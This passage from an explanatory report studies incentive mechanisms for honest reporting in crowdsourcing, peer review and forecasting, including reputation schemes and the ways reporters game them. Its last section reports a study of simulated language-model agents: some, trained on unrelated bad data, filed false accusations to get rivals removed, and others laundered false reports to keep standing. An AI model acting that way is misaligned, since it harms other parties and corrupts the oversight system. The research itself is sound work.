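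This limits the total income of a reporter whose accuracy never changes. The careless reporter is 0.1 below the minimum, so their scales can add up to at most 0.6/0.1 = 6, or about six full bundles' pay, even if they answer thousands of bundles. A reporter who guesses at random can collect at most three. For someone just below the minimum, at 0.69, the limit is 60, so PropeRBoost takes much longer to stop paying workers who are nearly good enough.

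### How long a good reporter waits for full pay

The good reporter reaches half pay after roughly 95 bundles, as calculated earlier, or 93 without random variation. At 12 tasks per bundle, that is over 1,100 tasks. The first bundle earns 9% of full pay. A reporter whose effort costs 30% of full pay would work at a loss for about 59 bundles.

Radanovic and Faltings prove that the total pay a good reporter misses out on is limited, however long they stay. Their theorem applies to reporters above a second threshold, p_u, which is higher than p_l. If the scores vary a lot, η must be less than A · (p_u − p_l). If their variance is smaller than their average, any η up to ½ will do. Let h be the average growth of ln ρ per round. The total missed pay, in full bundles, is then at most

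(2/h) · ln((1 + ρ₀)/ρ₀) + 1/(e^(h²/4) − 1).

With these settings, the bound on the shortfall is roughly 7,000 bundles, which is of little use for a simulation of 500. Adding up the shortfall directly gives about 100 bundles, so the good reporter earns around 80% of full pay over the simulation.

The starting value of ρ sets the balance between careless reporters and honest newcomers. The table keeps the other settings unchanged, leaves out random variation, and lists pay in full bundles.

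| Starting ρ | Pay scale for the first bundle | Most a careless reporter can collect | Bundles until a good reporter gets half pay | Pay a good reporter misses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 6 | 93 | 97 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.6 | 187 | 187 |

Dividing the starting value by ten also divides the careless reporter's limit by ten, but it adds 93 bundles to the good reporter's wait. The influence limiter has the same logarithmic trade-off, but there the system loses information by ignoring useful ratings, while in PropeRBoost the loss falls on the newcomer. The careless reporter's limit applies to each account separately, so it weakens if people can open new ones.

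Raising η to ½ would shorten the good reporter's wait to about 47 bundles and halve the careless reporter's limit. The theorem allows this value because averaging over 12 tasks makes the scores steady enough. However, pay would swing more after a lucky or unlucky bundle.

### Reporters whose accuracy varies

A reporter might work hard in some rounds and guess in others. Radanovic and Faltings claim that a reporter's average pay per round goes to zero if their average accuracy settles at any level below p_l.

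The claim is correct, but the printed proof wrongly assumes that once average accuracy has settled below p_l, accuracy in every later round is also below p_l. A reporter who alternates between an accuracy of 0.85 and pure guessing averages 0.675 but exceeds 0.7 in half of the rounds.

Following ln ρ instead repairs the proof. Each round adds ln(1 + η · score) to it, which is never more than η · score. After T rounds, therefore,

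ln ρ ≤ ln ρ₀ + η · (sum of all scores).

The sum of the scores is A · T · (average accuracy − p_l), plus luck. The luck in each round is bounded and averages zero regardless of earlier rounds, so its total grows much more slowly than T. If the average accuracy settles below p_l, the first term falls in proportion to T and eventually outweighs the luck, so ln ρ falls without limit and σ goes to zero. Since the normal payment has a maximum, average pay also goes to zero.

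The argument holds for any order of good and bad rounds, even when reporters base their effort on their own standing. In the alternating example, a good round multiplies ρ by 1.025 and a guessing round multiplies it by 0.967. Each pair of rounds therefore lowers ρ by about 0.9%, so ρ halves roughly every 150 rounds.

### Holding a standing at a chosen level

The theorem doesn't cover a reporter who stays just above the minimum. Radanovic and Faltings tested this case with a strategy called keepRep. The reporter works honestly, with accuracy 0.85, whenever ρ is below its starting value of 0.1, and carelessly, with accuracy 0.6, whenever it is above. The average accuracy had to stay at 0.71, slightly above the minimum of 0.7. This matches the formula, because an unlucky bundle lowers ln ρ a little more than an equally lucky one raises it.

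An average of 0.71 means honest work on about 44% of bundles, but in Radanovic and Faltings's test, a reporter using the strategy earns only about 9% of full pay.

But a reporter can use the same strategy at a higher pay scale. After about 180 honest bundles, ρ reaches 9 and the pay scale reaches 90%. The reporter can then hold it there with the same 44% of the work, and working on every bundle would raise it by at most 10 percentage points. PropeRBoost enforces the minimum accuracy on average but gives reporters near the top little reason to exceed it, so any further incentive has to come from the normal payment.

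The platform could raise the minimum to p_l = 0.8. The same reporter would then have to work on about 80% of bundles to keep their standing. But the good reporter would be only 0.05 above the minimum and would need about 300 bundles to reach half pay.

### The two simulations

The main simulation had 50 other workers and used Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the normal payment. Without PropeRBoost, honest work earned only about 0.09 more per bundle than careless work, and payments for each kind of work had a standard deviation of about 0.07.

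Radanovic and Faltings think a worker would be unlikely to notice the difference. This is probably true after one bundle, but a worker who kept records could see the difference after about ten. Their stronger point is that a gap of 0.09 may not make up for the extra effort, so careless work can leave the worker better off.

With PropeRBoost, the honest worker's pay scale approached 1 and the careless worker's quickly approached 0, so the gap in pay grew to nearly the honest worker's full normal payment. But when a worker was honest for 250 bundles and then careless for 250, the pay scale added up to about the same total in both halves. Based on the average scores, ρ reaches almost 50 after 250 honest bundles and then takes about 230 careless ones to fall back to 1. The loss bound allows this because the worker had already done a lot of work above the minimum.

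The second simulation used measurements of ultrafine particles at 200 places in Zurich. Radanovic and Faltings added random noise to create 8,800 hourly periods, about a year's worth. In each period, one sensor reported from a random place and a trusted sensor measured somewhere else. A statistical model predicted from the trusted measurement whether pollution at the first place was above or below its expected level. This prediction, which served as the estimated answer, was right only about 60% of the time.

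The normal payment barely distinguished honest sensors, which averaged 0.58, from sensors that added heavy noise, which averaged 0.56, with standard deviations of about 0.1. PropeRBoost separated the two groups clearly by the end. The keepRep strategy needed an average accuracy of 0.81 here, compared with a minimum of 0.75.

The weak estimate slows changes in a reporter's standing. With one noisy score per hour, Radanovic and Faltings set η to about 0.02. An honest sensor with an accuracy of 0.86 would then need roughly eight months of hourly readings to reach half pay. This might suit a sensor that runs unattended, but few people would wait that long.

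Neither simulation involved people, and every simulated reporter followed a fixed plan. The simulations show that the pay scales move as the theory predicts, but not that workers would put in more effort in response. Radanovic and Faltings call an experimental comparison with existing payment schemes the most challenging next step.

### When the platform overrates its own estimate

To set PropeRBoost's cutoff, k, the platform must know how accurate the estimated answers are. If it thinks 90% are right but many workers have become careless and only 60% are, k is too high. An honest reporter with an accuracy of 0.85 then averages −0.075 instead of +0.100, and their pay scale falls toward zero along with everyone else's. With these settings, the honest reporter starts to lose standing when the estimate's true accuracy drops below about 73%. The loss bound then fails as a measure of good work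 because it depends on the same assumed accuracy.

This mistake is realistic. *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* reports that popular algorithms for inferring answers greatly overestimated their own accuracy when the labels were poor. PropeRBoost's simulation used a different algorithm, but a platform should probably check that algorithm's accuracy on a few tasks with known answers. This would need far fewer such tasks than checking every worker separately.

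The same work proposes a pay scale that all workers share. A worker's payment for a task is

scale · (score − ½) + a fixed amount,

where the score is the estimated chance that the worker's answer is correct. A learning algorithm raises or lowers the scale after each round to find the level at which better answers are worth their cost. Honest effort is a worker's best choice, if the others also make it, when the scale exceeds the worker's effort cost per task divided by their accuracy minus one half. For an accuracy of 0.85, that is about 2.9 times the effort cost, and for 0.7, five times.

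With a shared scale, newcomers don't have to wait for normal pay, and nobody can build up a standing to exploit later. But the scale has to be high enough for the worker who needs the strongest incentive, so the platform overpays the others. And because one person's careless work hardly changes a scale that depends on everybody, the payment for the current task has to provide the whole incentive. Under PropeRBoost, the reporter's future pay is also at stake.

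## Under what conditions does honesty stay the best plan over many rounds?

PropeRBoost caps what a careless reporter can collect, but that doesn't make honest work the better choice for someone who could do it. Honest work is the better choice only if the income at stake in later rounds outweighs the effort saved by slacking now, and if telling the truth is the way to raise the reputation that brings in that income. Some reputation scores fail the second condition even when every payment rewards honesty.

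### How patient a worker has to be

*Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* describes a protocol that excludes careless workers, which makes the stakes easy to calculate. A requester pays a fixed price p before the worker starts. Working costs the worker c, and slacking costs nothing. The requester then reports whether the worker solved the task and, having already paid, gains nothing by lying.

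Each worker has a standing, a whole number from 0 to K, and only workers with a standing of at least h get tasks. A good report adds a point, up to K, and a bad one subtracts a point. A worker at h whose report is bad drops to 0 instead, then regains one point per round without working, so the exclusion lasts h rounds.

The simplest case has K = h and no mistaken reports. A worker who slacks once saves c, then earns nothing for h rounds in which an honest worker would have earned p − c each time. A payment that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much, so honesty pays if

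c/(p − c) ≤ δ + δ² + … + δ^h.

In a repeated game of this kind, a worker who can't gain by slacking once and then returning to honest work can't gain from any more elaborate plan either, so checking single lapses is enough to show that honesty is the best plan.

With a price of 1 and a cost of 0.4, the left side is 0.67. A one-round exclusion works if δ is at least 0.67, and a five-round exclusion works if δ is at least about 0.40. Longer exclusions hardly help, since even a permanent ban requires δ to be at least c/p, which is also 0.40. Fees make the condition harder to meet. If the platform keeps 20% of the price, the left side rises to 1, and a five-round exclusion works if δ is at least 0.51.

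The same comparison applies in peer review when a reviewer's rating decides who reviews their own papers. A reviewer whose rating falls gets a run of worse reviews, where a crowd worker would lose income.

### Mistaken reports

Requesters sometimes reject good work or accept bad work. Suppose a worker gets a bad report with probability a after working and with probability d after slacking. Slacking then raises the chance of exclusion only by d − a. The income at risk is also smaller, because honest workers now spend some of their time excluded. Writing S for δ + δ² + … + δ^h, the condition for K = h becomes

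c/(p − c) ≤ (d − a) · S / (1 + a · S).

Under the protocol's assumptions, both kinds of mistake have the same small probability α, so a = α and d = 1 − α. For a price of 1 and a cost of 0.4, the table gives the lowest δ at which honesty is the best plan. The last column gives the share of rounds in which an honest worker has access to tasks.

| Length of exclusion | No mistakes | 5% mistakes | 20% mistakes | Access for honest workers, 5% mistakes |
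|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.67 | 0.77 | impossible | 95% |
| 2 rounds | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 5 rounds | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 80% |
| permanent | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0% in the long run |

Since every extra round of exclusion also hits honest workers, the platform should choose the shortest one that still deters slacking.

Comparison with a peer is a far noisier signal than a requester's verdict. Suppose a platform treats each mismatch with a peer as a bad report. In the photograph example, an honest reporter mismatches 24% of the time and a random reporter 32%. With these values for a and d, the right side of the condition can't exceed 0.08/0.24, or one third, however patient the reporter is. Honest work is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than a quarter of the price.

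Larger batches solve much of this problem. If the platform judges each reporter on 100 photographs at a time and excludes anyone with 71 matches or fewer, it excludes about 15% of honest reporters and 77% of those who report at random. With a cost of 0.4 and a five-round exclusion, a δ of 0.57 is enough to keep honesty the best plan.

### Warnings before exclusion

In the full protocol, K can be higher than h, so workers with a good record get some warnings before they lose access. The designers prove that the incentive to work is then weakest for workers with the top score. If there are no mistakes, these workers have no incentive to work, because they can slack, lose a point and earn it back in the next round. The designers conclude that a working protocol needs both a minimum and a maximum rate of mistakes, although by their own condition the minimum applies only to protocols with warnings.

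They also show that if workers comply, total welfare rises with K and falls with h. The best protocol therefore has as many warnings and as short an exclusion as the incentives allow, but adding warnings requires a longer exclusion. With a cost of 0.2, a δ of 0.9 and 5% mistakes, one round of exclusion is enough if there are no warnings. With a single warning, the exclusion has to last 13 rounds, and the share of rounds in which honest workers have access rises only from 95% to 97%. With a cost of 0.4, a single warning fails even if the exclusion is permanent, because slacking at the top saves 0.4 and lowers expected future income by only about 0.21.

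Xie, Lui and Towsley (2016), in *Design and Analysis of Incentive and Reputation Mechanisms for Online Crowdsourcing Systems*, study a similar choice on sites like UpWork, where clients hire freelancers. Several workers solve the same task, and the client rewards their favorite. A worker may be skilled at one task but not another, and the platform aims to get workers to turn down tasks they would do badly. It counts each worker's errors, blocks the worker for a set number of rounds when the count reaches a limit, and then resets the count to zero.

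If requesters never make mistakes, any limit above one error before a worker is blocked fails, because workers accept unsuitable tasks until they are one error short of the limit. If requesters do make mistakes, a higher limit protects skilled workers but requires higher rewards. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, requesters wrongly mark down 5% of the best work and a block lasts 100 rounds. Raising the limit from 10 errors to 30 increases the share of active workers from 77% to 91%, by their formula. But the reward for each task has to rise from 3.4 to 5.5 times the cost of a skilled worker's effort, because workers who can make more errors before being blocked are deterred only by a larger loss of income.

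The cheapest design blocks people permanently after one error. With any mistaken ratings, it eventually blocks everybody.

### The last round

All these conditions assume that the work has no known end. If both sides know that round 20 is the last, slacking in that round has no consequences, so the worker takes the payment and does nothing.

Whether workers make an effort before the last round depends on the requesters. If requesters pay for round 20 anyway, the threat of losing pay still works in round 19, because a worker who slacks in that round loses the whole payment for round 20. Only the work in round 20 is lost. But requesters who expect no work in round 20 will refuse to pay for it. Round 19 then becomes the last round that matters, requesters refuse to pay for it for the same reason, and so on back to the first round. A platform can prevent this by committing to pay for the last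 round.

It can also keep reporters uncertain about which round is the last. A reporter's δ is then multiplied by the probability they assign to another round. Someone who doesn't discount the future but has a one-in-three chance of leaving after each round has a δ of 0.67. By the first column of the table, this person is just patient enough for a one-round exclusion to keep them honest. Short-term workers need a longer exclusion or a different incentive.

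A payment such as RPTSC rewards honest work in the current round and doesn't depend on future rounds, so it still works in the last one. REFORM loses some of this advantage because its theorem treats a reporter's standing as fixed, as it is in the last round. Reporters at the very top of the ranking can gain by lying then, since there are no later rounds to discourage them.

### Reputations that fade

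A long good record can itself weaken the incentive to report honestly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player whose partners see only noisy results of what he does and suspect that he may be the kind of person who always behaves well. An ordinary, selfish player may behave well for a long time to keep that suspicion alive. But Cripps and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the partners eventually learn what kind of player he is, and behavior returns to what it would have been if they had known from the start.

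A player whose reputation is strong enough to be valuable can slack a little without much harm to it, because his partners are almost sure that he is good and put a bad result down to chance. If he slacks often enough to benefit, the bad results add up and show that he is slacking.

A plain average has a similar weakness. Suppose an honest reporter has matched peers on 76% of 1,000 photographs and then guesses on the next 50. The average falls to 75.6%, a drop well within the normal random variation of about 1.3 points. A forgetting factor limits how much a good record can hide later guessing.

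Cripps and colleagues' result doesn't apply to the exclusion protocol, because the threat of exclusion depends only on a rule that the platform follows in every round, not on anyone's opinion of the worker. A platform that commits to such a rule can maintain the incentive for honesty permanently. If managers can overlook a bad month from a trusted worker, the incentive probably won't last indefinitely.

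### When the truth pays but lowers the standing

Excluding reporters with 71 matches or fewer would deter people who guess at random, but it would do little to deter someone who calls every photograph acceptable (A). That person averages 80 matches in 100 and would be excluded less than 2% of the time, compared with about 15% for an honest reporter.

Reporters who do look at the photographs have a similar temptation. One who saw something objectionable (B) earns more under RPTSC by saying B, but is more likely to match a peer by saying A (60% against 40%). If the platform pays by RPTSC but computes standings from matches, the reporter has to choose between current pay and standing. Saying A costs 1.25α in pay and gains 0.2 matches on average, so lying is worthwhile if an extra match brings more than 6.25α in later income. A reporter near a cutoff could easily value a match that highly. Patience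 makes the problem worse here, because patient reporters put more weight on later income.

TERM avoids this trap because a match on B scores four times as much as a match on A. A newcomer who saw B can expect a standing of about 0.44 after saying B and 0.40 after saying A. Saying B also gives a higher expected standing for those who start with higher standings.

But the shape of the curve matters too. Setting b = −10 in TERM's Gompertz curve would make newcomers' standings rise slowly, but it would also encourage newcomers to gamble. For example, if a reporter's older scores add up to 1 after fading and the reporter has just seen A, reporting B would give an expected standing about 30% higher than reporting A. This happens because the curve bends upward there, so a small chance of a big score raises expected standing more than a good chance of a small one.

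Cutoffs and prizes create the same kind of distortion. Zhang and colleagues point out that student graders often care about their letter grade rather than their score, and that platforms like to pay a bonus for scores above a threshold because it is cheap.

### Scores that make honesty best for any purpose

A scoring rule meets Zhang and colleagues' stricter standard, stochastic dominance, if an honest reporter with an honest peer is at least as likely as any other to reach every possible score:

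P(score ≥ t | honest) ≥ P(score ≥ t | any other strategy), for every number t.

By a standard result in economics, this condition is equivalent to honesty maximizing the average of every increasing function of the score. The platform can therefore turn the score into a grade, a bonus, a standing or an exclusion without checking the shape of each conversion. The same holds when conversions are chained. If a better round score never lowers the standing, and a better standing never lowers future income, then lying can't raise average future income through the standing.

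The truth serum behind RPTSC fails this test. It gives its highest score when two people match on the rarest answer, which here is B. An honest reporter gets that score on 8% of photographs, while someone who calls everything B gets it on 20%. A platform that rewards only top scores would therefore favor people who answer B without looking.

Output agreement passes only if reporters always expect to be in the majority, and a reporter who saw B does not. Zhang and colleagues find no existing rule that passes without strong assumptions about how reporters' observations are related. They offer two ways to build such a rule.

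One option is for the platform to turn the score into a lottery by rescaling it to lie between 0 and 1 and using it as the probability of winning one point. A reporter then gets either 1 or 0, so the strategy with the highest average score has the best chance of winning and is best for any purpose. In the photograph example with RPTSC, a match on B always wins, a match on A wins with probability 0.25, and a mismatch never wins. An honest reporter wins 25% of the time and a blind reporter 20%, whatever the blind reporter answers.

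A single lottery for a whole batch wastes most of the information, so Zhang and colleagues divide the tasks into separate groups, hold a lottery for each group and average the results. Each lottery still adds noise.

Their other rule, enforced agreement, works for tasks with two possible answers. The platform decides in advance how many times each reporter should give each answer, for example 80 As and 20 Bs in a batch of 100. If a reporter says A 83 times, the platform changes three randomly chosen As to Bs. It then counts matches in the usual way. Calling everything A no longer helps, because the platform changes 20 randomly chosen answers to B. The reporter then averages 68 matches, the same as with any other blind strategy, while an honest reporter averages about 75.

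Under this rule, the total number of As and Bs doesn't change, so a lie can only put answers on the wrong photographs. Suppose a reporter swaps the answers on two photographs, one where they saw A and one where they saw B. The honest answers would match with probabilities 0.85 and 0.40, but the swapped answers match with probabilities 0.15 and 0.60, so each swap loses half a match on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that enforced agreement meets the stricter standard for any target, provided that two reporters' observations are positively correlated. With three or more possible answers, the rule no longer meets that standard, because some ways of relabeling the answers can beat honesty for some purposes.

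Scores that meet the stricter standard respond less to effort. Zhang and colleagues measure this response with sensitivity, the rate at which the average score rises with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. The table compares rules on the photographs, where effort means looking rather than guessing.

| Rule | Average gain from looking, per photograph | Standard deviation | Sensitivity | Photographs needed for the same reliability |
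|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPTSC payment | 0.25α | 1.22α | 0.20 | 100 |
| RPTSC as a lottery on each photograph | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.12 | about 310 |
| Enforced agreement, 80 A and 20 B | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.18 | about 125 |

The lottery needs three times as many photographs as plain RPTSC to tell a worker from a guesser. Enforced agreement needs only about a quarter more, and it also fixes the exclusion rule. If the platform excludes anyone with 71 matches or fewer after enforcement, honesty becomes the best plan at a δ of about 0.58, almost the same as before, and workers can no longer avoid exclusion by calling everything A.

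Zhang and colleagues tested how much the rules cost in a simulation based on how people agreed when labeling chemical compounds. Fifty simulated reporters each answered 50 of 500 tasks, and the researchers calculated the smallest total payment that would make a given level of effort an equilibrium. Enforced agreement with a bonus for scores in the top quarter cost less than any rule with payments proportional to the score, and the savings grew with the level of effort. Even a target of equal numbers of each answer, which requires no knowledge of the base rates, did better than the truth serum as a lottery in most settings. Because the simulated reporters respond exactly as the theory assumes, these results show what the rules could save but not how people would behave.

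### Forecasters who want influence

Forecasts are easier to score than photograph labels because the outcome eventually becomes known, but forecasters who care about their reputation can still have a reason to misreport. Many algorithms for combining forecasts give each expert a weight, which acts as a reputation score, and multiply it after every event by 1 − η · loss, where the loss measures how wrong the forecast was and η sets the speed of learning.

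Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, ask what an expert who wants a high weight would report. Suppose the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. An expert who thinks the event is 49% likely minimizes the expected loss by forecasting 0%. If a second expert is certain the event will happen, the platform receives forecasts of 0% and 100%, which tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favor the event. Roughgarden and Schrijvers note that the election site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by this kind of distance.

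Experts provably tell the truth if and only if the factor that multiplies their weight is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the highest expected score when the forecast equals the expert's belief. Squared distance gives such a factor, so a platform that uses it to measure loss can keep the usual algorithm. The result also holds for groups of experts who pool their weight, although collusion breaks most mechanisms of this kind.

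A platform that measures error by the plain distance between forecast and outcome has to accept less accuracy when experts are selfish. With honest experts, the standard algorithm that always picks one outcome loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run. With selfish experts, it can lose four times as much as the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers' truthful version, which updates weights by a different scoring rule, lowers this to 3.41 times. Algorithms that pick at random lose about as much as the best expert in the long run when experts are honest, while Roughgarden and Schrijvers' best truthful one is guaranteed to lose at most 2.62 times as much. They also prove that no algorithm in a broad class, truthful or not, can completely close the gap between selfish and honest experts.

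Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that experts care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. When experts try to maximize their share, even squared distance fails to keep honesty the best plan. Suppose three experts start with equal weights, two forecast 0%, and the third believes 50%. If the event happens, the other two lose a lot of weight, so each unit of the third expert's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The third expert therefore does better by forecasting above 50%, with a best report of about 53% when η = ½.

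Their remedy, the Weighted-Score Update, compares each expert's loss with the weighted average loss of all the experts:

new share = old share · (1 − η · (own loss − average loss)).

The shares always add up to 1, so the platform never has to rescale them, and each expert's new share is a straight-line function of their own loss. With a proper loss such as squared distance, reporting truthfully maximizes that share. In the long run, the platform does almost as well per round as if it had followed the best expert throughout. Freeman and colleagues ran the rule on real forecasts of the 267 games in an American football season and found almost the same accuracy as the corresponding untruthful algorithm, though an algorithm tuned for squared distance did better. The forecasters made their predictions for a different contest, so the test measures accuracy but not incentives.

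The same idea works when the platform sees only the forecast it chooses to follow. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes rules that are linear in the loss as a simple way to keep experts truthful in this setting, but Freeman and colleagues' version learns more slowly in the worst case than the best algorithms that don't guarantee truthful reports.

The Weighted-Score Update makes honesty the best plan only for experts who don't look beyond their share in the next round. Experts who look further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though only by tiny amounts in Freeman and colleagues' examples. Freeman and colleagues proposed a lottery-based rule for such experts but couldn't prove that it learns to follow the best expert. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025) solved this problem with a related rule, FPL-ELF, in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness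 with Non-Myopic Experts*.

Before each new event, the platform draws one expert at random for each past event and gives that expert a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ · loss. The platform then follows the expert with the fewest points. With squared distance as the loss, an expert who forecast 80% for an event that happened has a 51% chance of a point if drawn, while one who forecast 50% has a 56% chance. A forecast affects the expert's future only through this probability, so truthful reporting is best whether the expert cares about the next round, the last round or any combination of rounds. The proof assumes that experts believe the events are independent.

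This is the lottery idea again, and it has the same drawback. A difference of five percentage points on a fraction of past events is a weak signal, so the platform needs many events to find the best expert. Komiyama and colleagues prove that its extra loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds times the number of experts. Under the Weighted-Score Update, the number of experts matters only through its logarithm.

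### Experts who want to look well informed

Sometimes clients, editors or voters judge for themselves how much an expert knows, instead of using a fixed formula to score the expert's forecasts. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen call this situation reputational cheap talk, and in two 2006 papers they show why experts in it don't pass on everything they know.

Suppose everybody expects inflation of 2%, and an expert's private research points to 4%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who assume the forecast is honest will infer that the research pointed to 4%, and will later compare that figure with actual inflation to judge how good the research was. But the expert expects inflation of 3%, and would therefore like clients to infer that the research pointed to 3%. A forecast of 2.5% achieves this, so the expert shades the forecast toward the common view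 to look better informed.

Clients who understand this will discount the forecast, so the shading stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that in equilibrium the forecasts become vaguer instead of shaded. The expert might credibly say "higher than expected" but not "3%". In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, they find the opposite distortion, with forecasters exaggerating their differences to stand out.

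A reviewer whose editor judges competence by how sensible the reviews look is in much the same position as the inflation expert. If the reviewer thinks a paper is brilliant but most submissions are mediocre, moderate praise is safer for the reviewer's reputation. An announced proper scoring rule removes the motive to shade reports this way, but the rule needs an outcome to score against, and a peer's opinion is a poor substitute when the peer is shading reports too.

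### A checklist of conditions

The table lists the conditions under which honesty stays the best plan, with the result behind each of them.

| Condition | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| The future income at risk, after discounting, exceeds the effort saved by slacking. | The exclusion condition in *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* |
| Slackers get bad reports much more often than honest workers do. | The same condition with mistaken reports, where only the gap d − a deters slacking |
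| Workers have no free errors to use up, unless mistaken ratings make some tolerance necessary. | Xie and colleagues: with perfect ratings, workers exploit any limit above one |
| Exclusions end. | Xie and colleagues: with mistaken ratings, permanent blocks eventually remove everyone |
| Nobody knows which round is last, or the last round's payment rewards honesty by itself. | Backward reasoning from the last round; RPTSC's truthful equilibrium needs no future |
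| Recent rounds keep their influence on a long record. | Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson: under noisy monitoring, reputations built on uncertainty about character don't last |
| Honesty improves the chance of reaching every score, if the platform uses cutoffs, grades or curves. | Zhang and colleagues: stochastic dominance |
| An expert's influence is a straight-line function of a proper loss, or depends on it only through a lottery. | Freeman and colleagues for the next round; Komiyama and colleagues for all later rounds |
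| A fixed rule, and not an impression of competence, decides the standing. | Ottaviani and Sørensen: experts who want to look well informed shade or blur their reports |
| The peers are honest too. | Jurca and Faltings: when a payment compares two-answer reports with one peer's, some lying equilibrium pays more than the honest one |

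## How do reporters game their standing?

The conditions for honest reporting rarely all hold at once, and reporters can profit from gaming their scores when any condition fails. One person can do this alone by choosing when to work, mixing false reports with good ones, or starting again under a new name. A group can do it by agreeing on their reports instead of looking at the tasks. Strangers can now do the same without having met, by using language models.

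### Living off a good record

Milking means earning a high standing honestly and then reporting without effort while still benefiting from it. Reporters lose the least standing this way when it is close to its ceiling. In TERM with λ = 0.9, a miss at the ceiling lowers ψ from 10 to 9, but the standing only from 0.993 to 0.989. After seven misses in a row, the standing is still 0.91.

The first miss barely lowers a reporter's standing because the Gompertz curve is flat at the top. If the platform used ψ/10 as the standing, the first miss would lower it by 0.1, more than 20 times the drop under the Gompertz curve. REFORM is less vulnerable because it compares ranks. When many honest reporters have scores near the maximum, one miss drops the milker below most of them.

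PropeRBoost's pay scale σ also flattens near 1. Take the good reporter from its main simulation, who does one careless bundle and then returns to honest work. An honest bundle raises ln ρ by about 0.025 and a careless one lowers it by about 0.017, so the lapse sets the reporter back by about 1.7 honest bundles. Each bundle of delay costs 1 − σ in the long run, which is the distance left to full pay. The whole lapse therefore costs about

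1.7 · (1 − σ)

bundles of full pay. At σ = 0.5, that is 0.85 of a bundle. At σ = 0.98, which the reporter reaches after 250 honest bundles, it is 0.03. If the normal payment is a fixed sum and honest work costs 30% of full pay more than careless work, slacking pays as soon as σ passes 0.82.

Capping ρ would shorten the time a reporter can be careless before ρ runs down. A careless reporter who starts at ρ = 50 has about 230 bundles before ρ falls to 1, compared with about 82 from ρ = 4. The cap doesn't weaken the limit on the platform's total loss. But a reporter at the cap regains the reputation lost on a careless bundle with the next honest one, so being careless on every other bundle carries almost no penalty.

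Occasional checks against known answers work better, because the penalty doesn't shrink as a reporter's standing rises. Suppose the platform checks one bundle in 100, requires 8 correct answers out of 12, and resets anyone who fails to ρ = 0.1. An honest reporter fails 2.4% of the checks and a careless one 56%. A reset costs a good reporter about 97 bundles of pay, so carelessness loses an extra 0.52 of a bundle's pay per bundle on average, more than the 0.3 it saves. An honest reporter loses about 0.02 of a bundle's pay per bundle to bad luck.

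### Mixing false reports with good ones

Laundering means mixing enough good reports with false ones to keep a usable standing. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied it among AI agents that compete with each other and can report rivals for breaking rules. Here a report is an accusation, and a small language model, the verifier, checks some of the accusations. Their first scheme, RepVote, gives an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports

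standing = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

This is the Beta average with a higher starting value, since newcomers begin at 2/3. When an agent reports a rival, the platform adds the agent's standing to the rival's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the rival's recent actions, and the platform removes the rival if the verifier finds a violation. The platform then updates the standings of everyone who reported the rival. A single report from a newcomer triggers a check, but an agent with a lower standing needs someone else to report the same rival.

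A launderer who files one valid report for every two false ones keeps a standing near 1/3 indefinitely. Two reports at that standing against the same rival still trigger a check. If the verifier mistakenly upholds a false report, it harms the rival, and the platform counts it as valid, which raises the launderer's standing.

Counting each false report three times would push this launderer down to 0.14, but the standing would still settle there and stop falling. Ye and Steinhardt's second scheme, EscRepVote, makes each false report cost more than the last. The j-th one costs k·j, so with k = 3 the first counts as 3 false reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9:

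standing = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k · (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The score of any agent that keeps filing false reports at a steady rate now falls toward zero. To keep a score of 2/3 or above, an agent with f false reports needs at least 3f(f + 1) valid ones, which is 6 for one false report, 18 for two and 330 for ten. The table compares the three rules. Its second column assumes that the agent files all its valid reports before any false ones, which combines milking and laundering.

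| Rule | False reports possible in 300 without dropping below 2/3 | Long-run standing with two false reports for each valid one | Honest reporter with 5% errors, after 200 reports | The same after 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | 100 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each false report counts three times | 42 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| EscRepVote, k = 3 | 9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.20 |

### What the simulated agents did

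Ye and Steinhardt tested the schemes in three simulated environments. In one, agents market products on social media and compete for votes. In another, chatbot services compete for users, and in the third, fishing companies share a lake. Half of the agents in each run were bad, and there were four kinds of bad agent. One was a language model the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the environments. The other three were models whose prompts ranged from telling them to win at all costs to explicitly telling them to abuse the reporting system. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent with eight random seeds for 15 rounds.

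At first, any report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the agents with the unrelated bad training filed many false reports, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to abuse the system. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real violations, probably because a rival's overfishing hurts everyone.

To compare rules, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of bad agents removed against the share of good agents removed. They then divided the area under that curve by the area for random removal, so a rule that scores 1 does no better than chance. Besides their two reputation schemes, they tried checking every report ("Checked") and removing anyone whose report the verifier rejects ("Backfire").

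| Rule | Lowest result in 12 settings | Highest result | Settings where it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report removes its target | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
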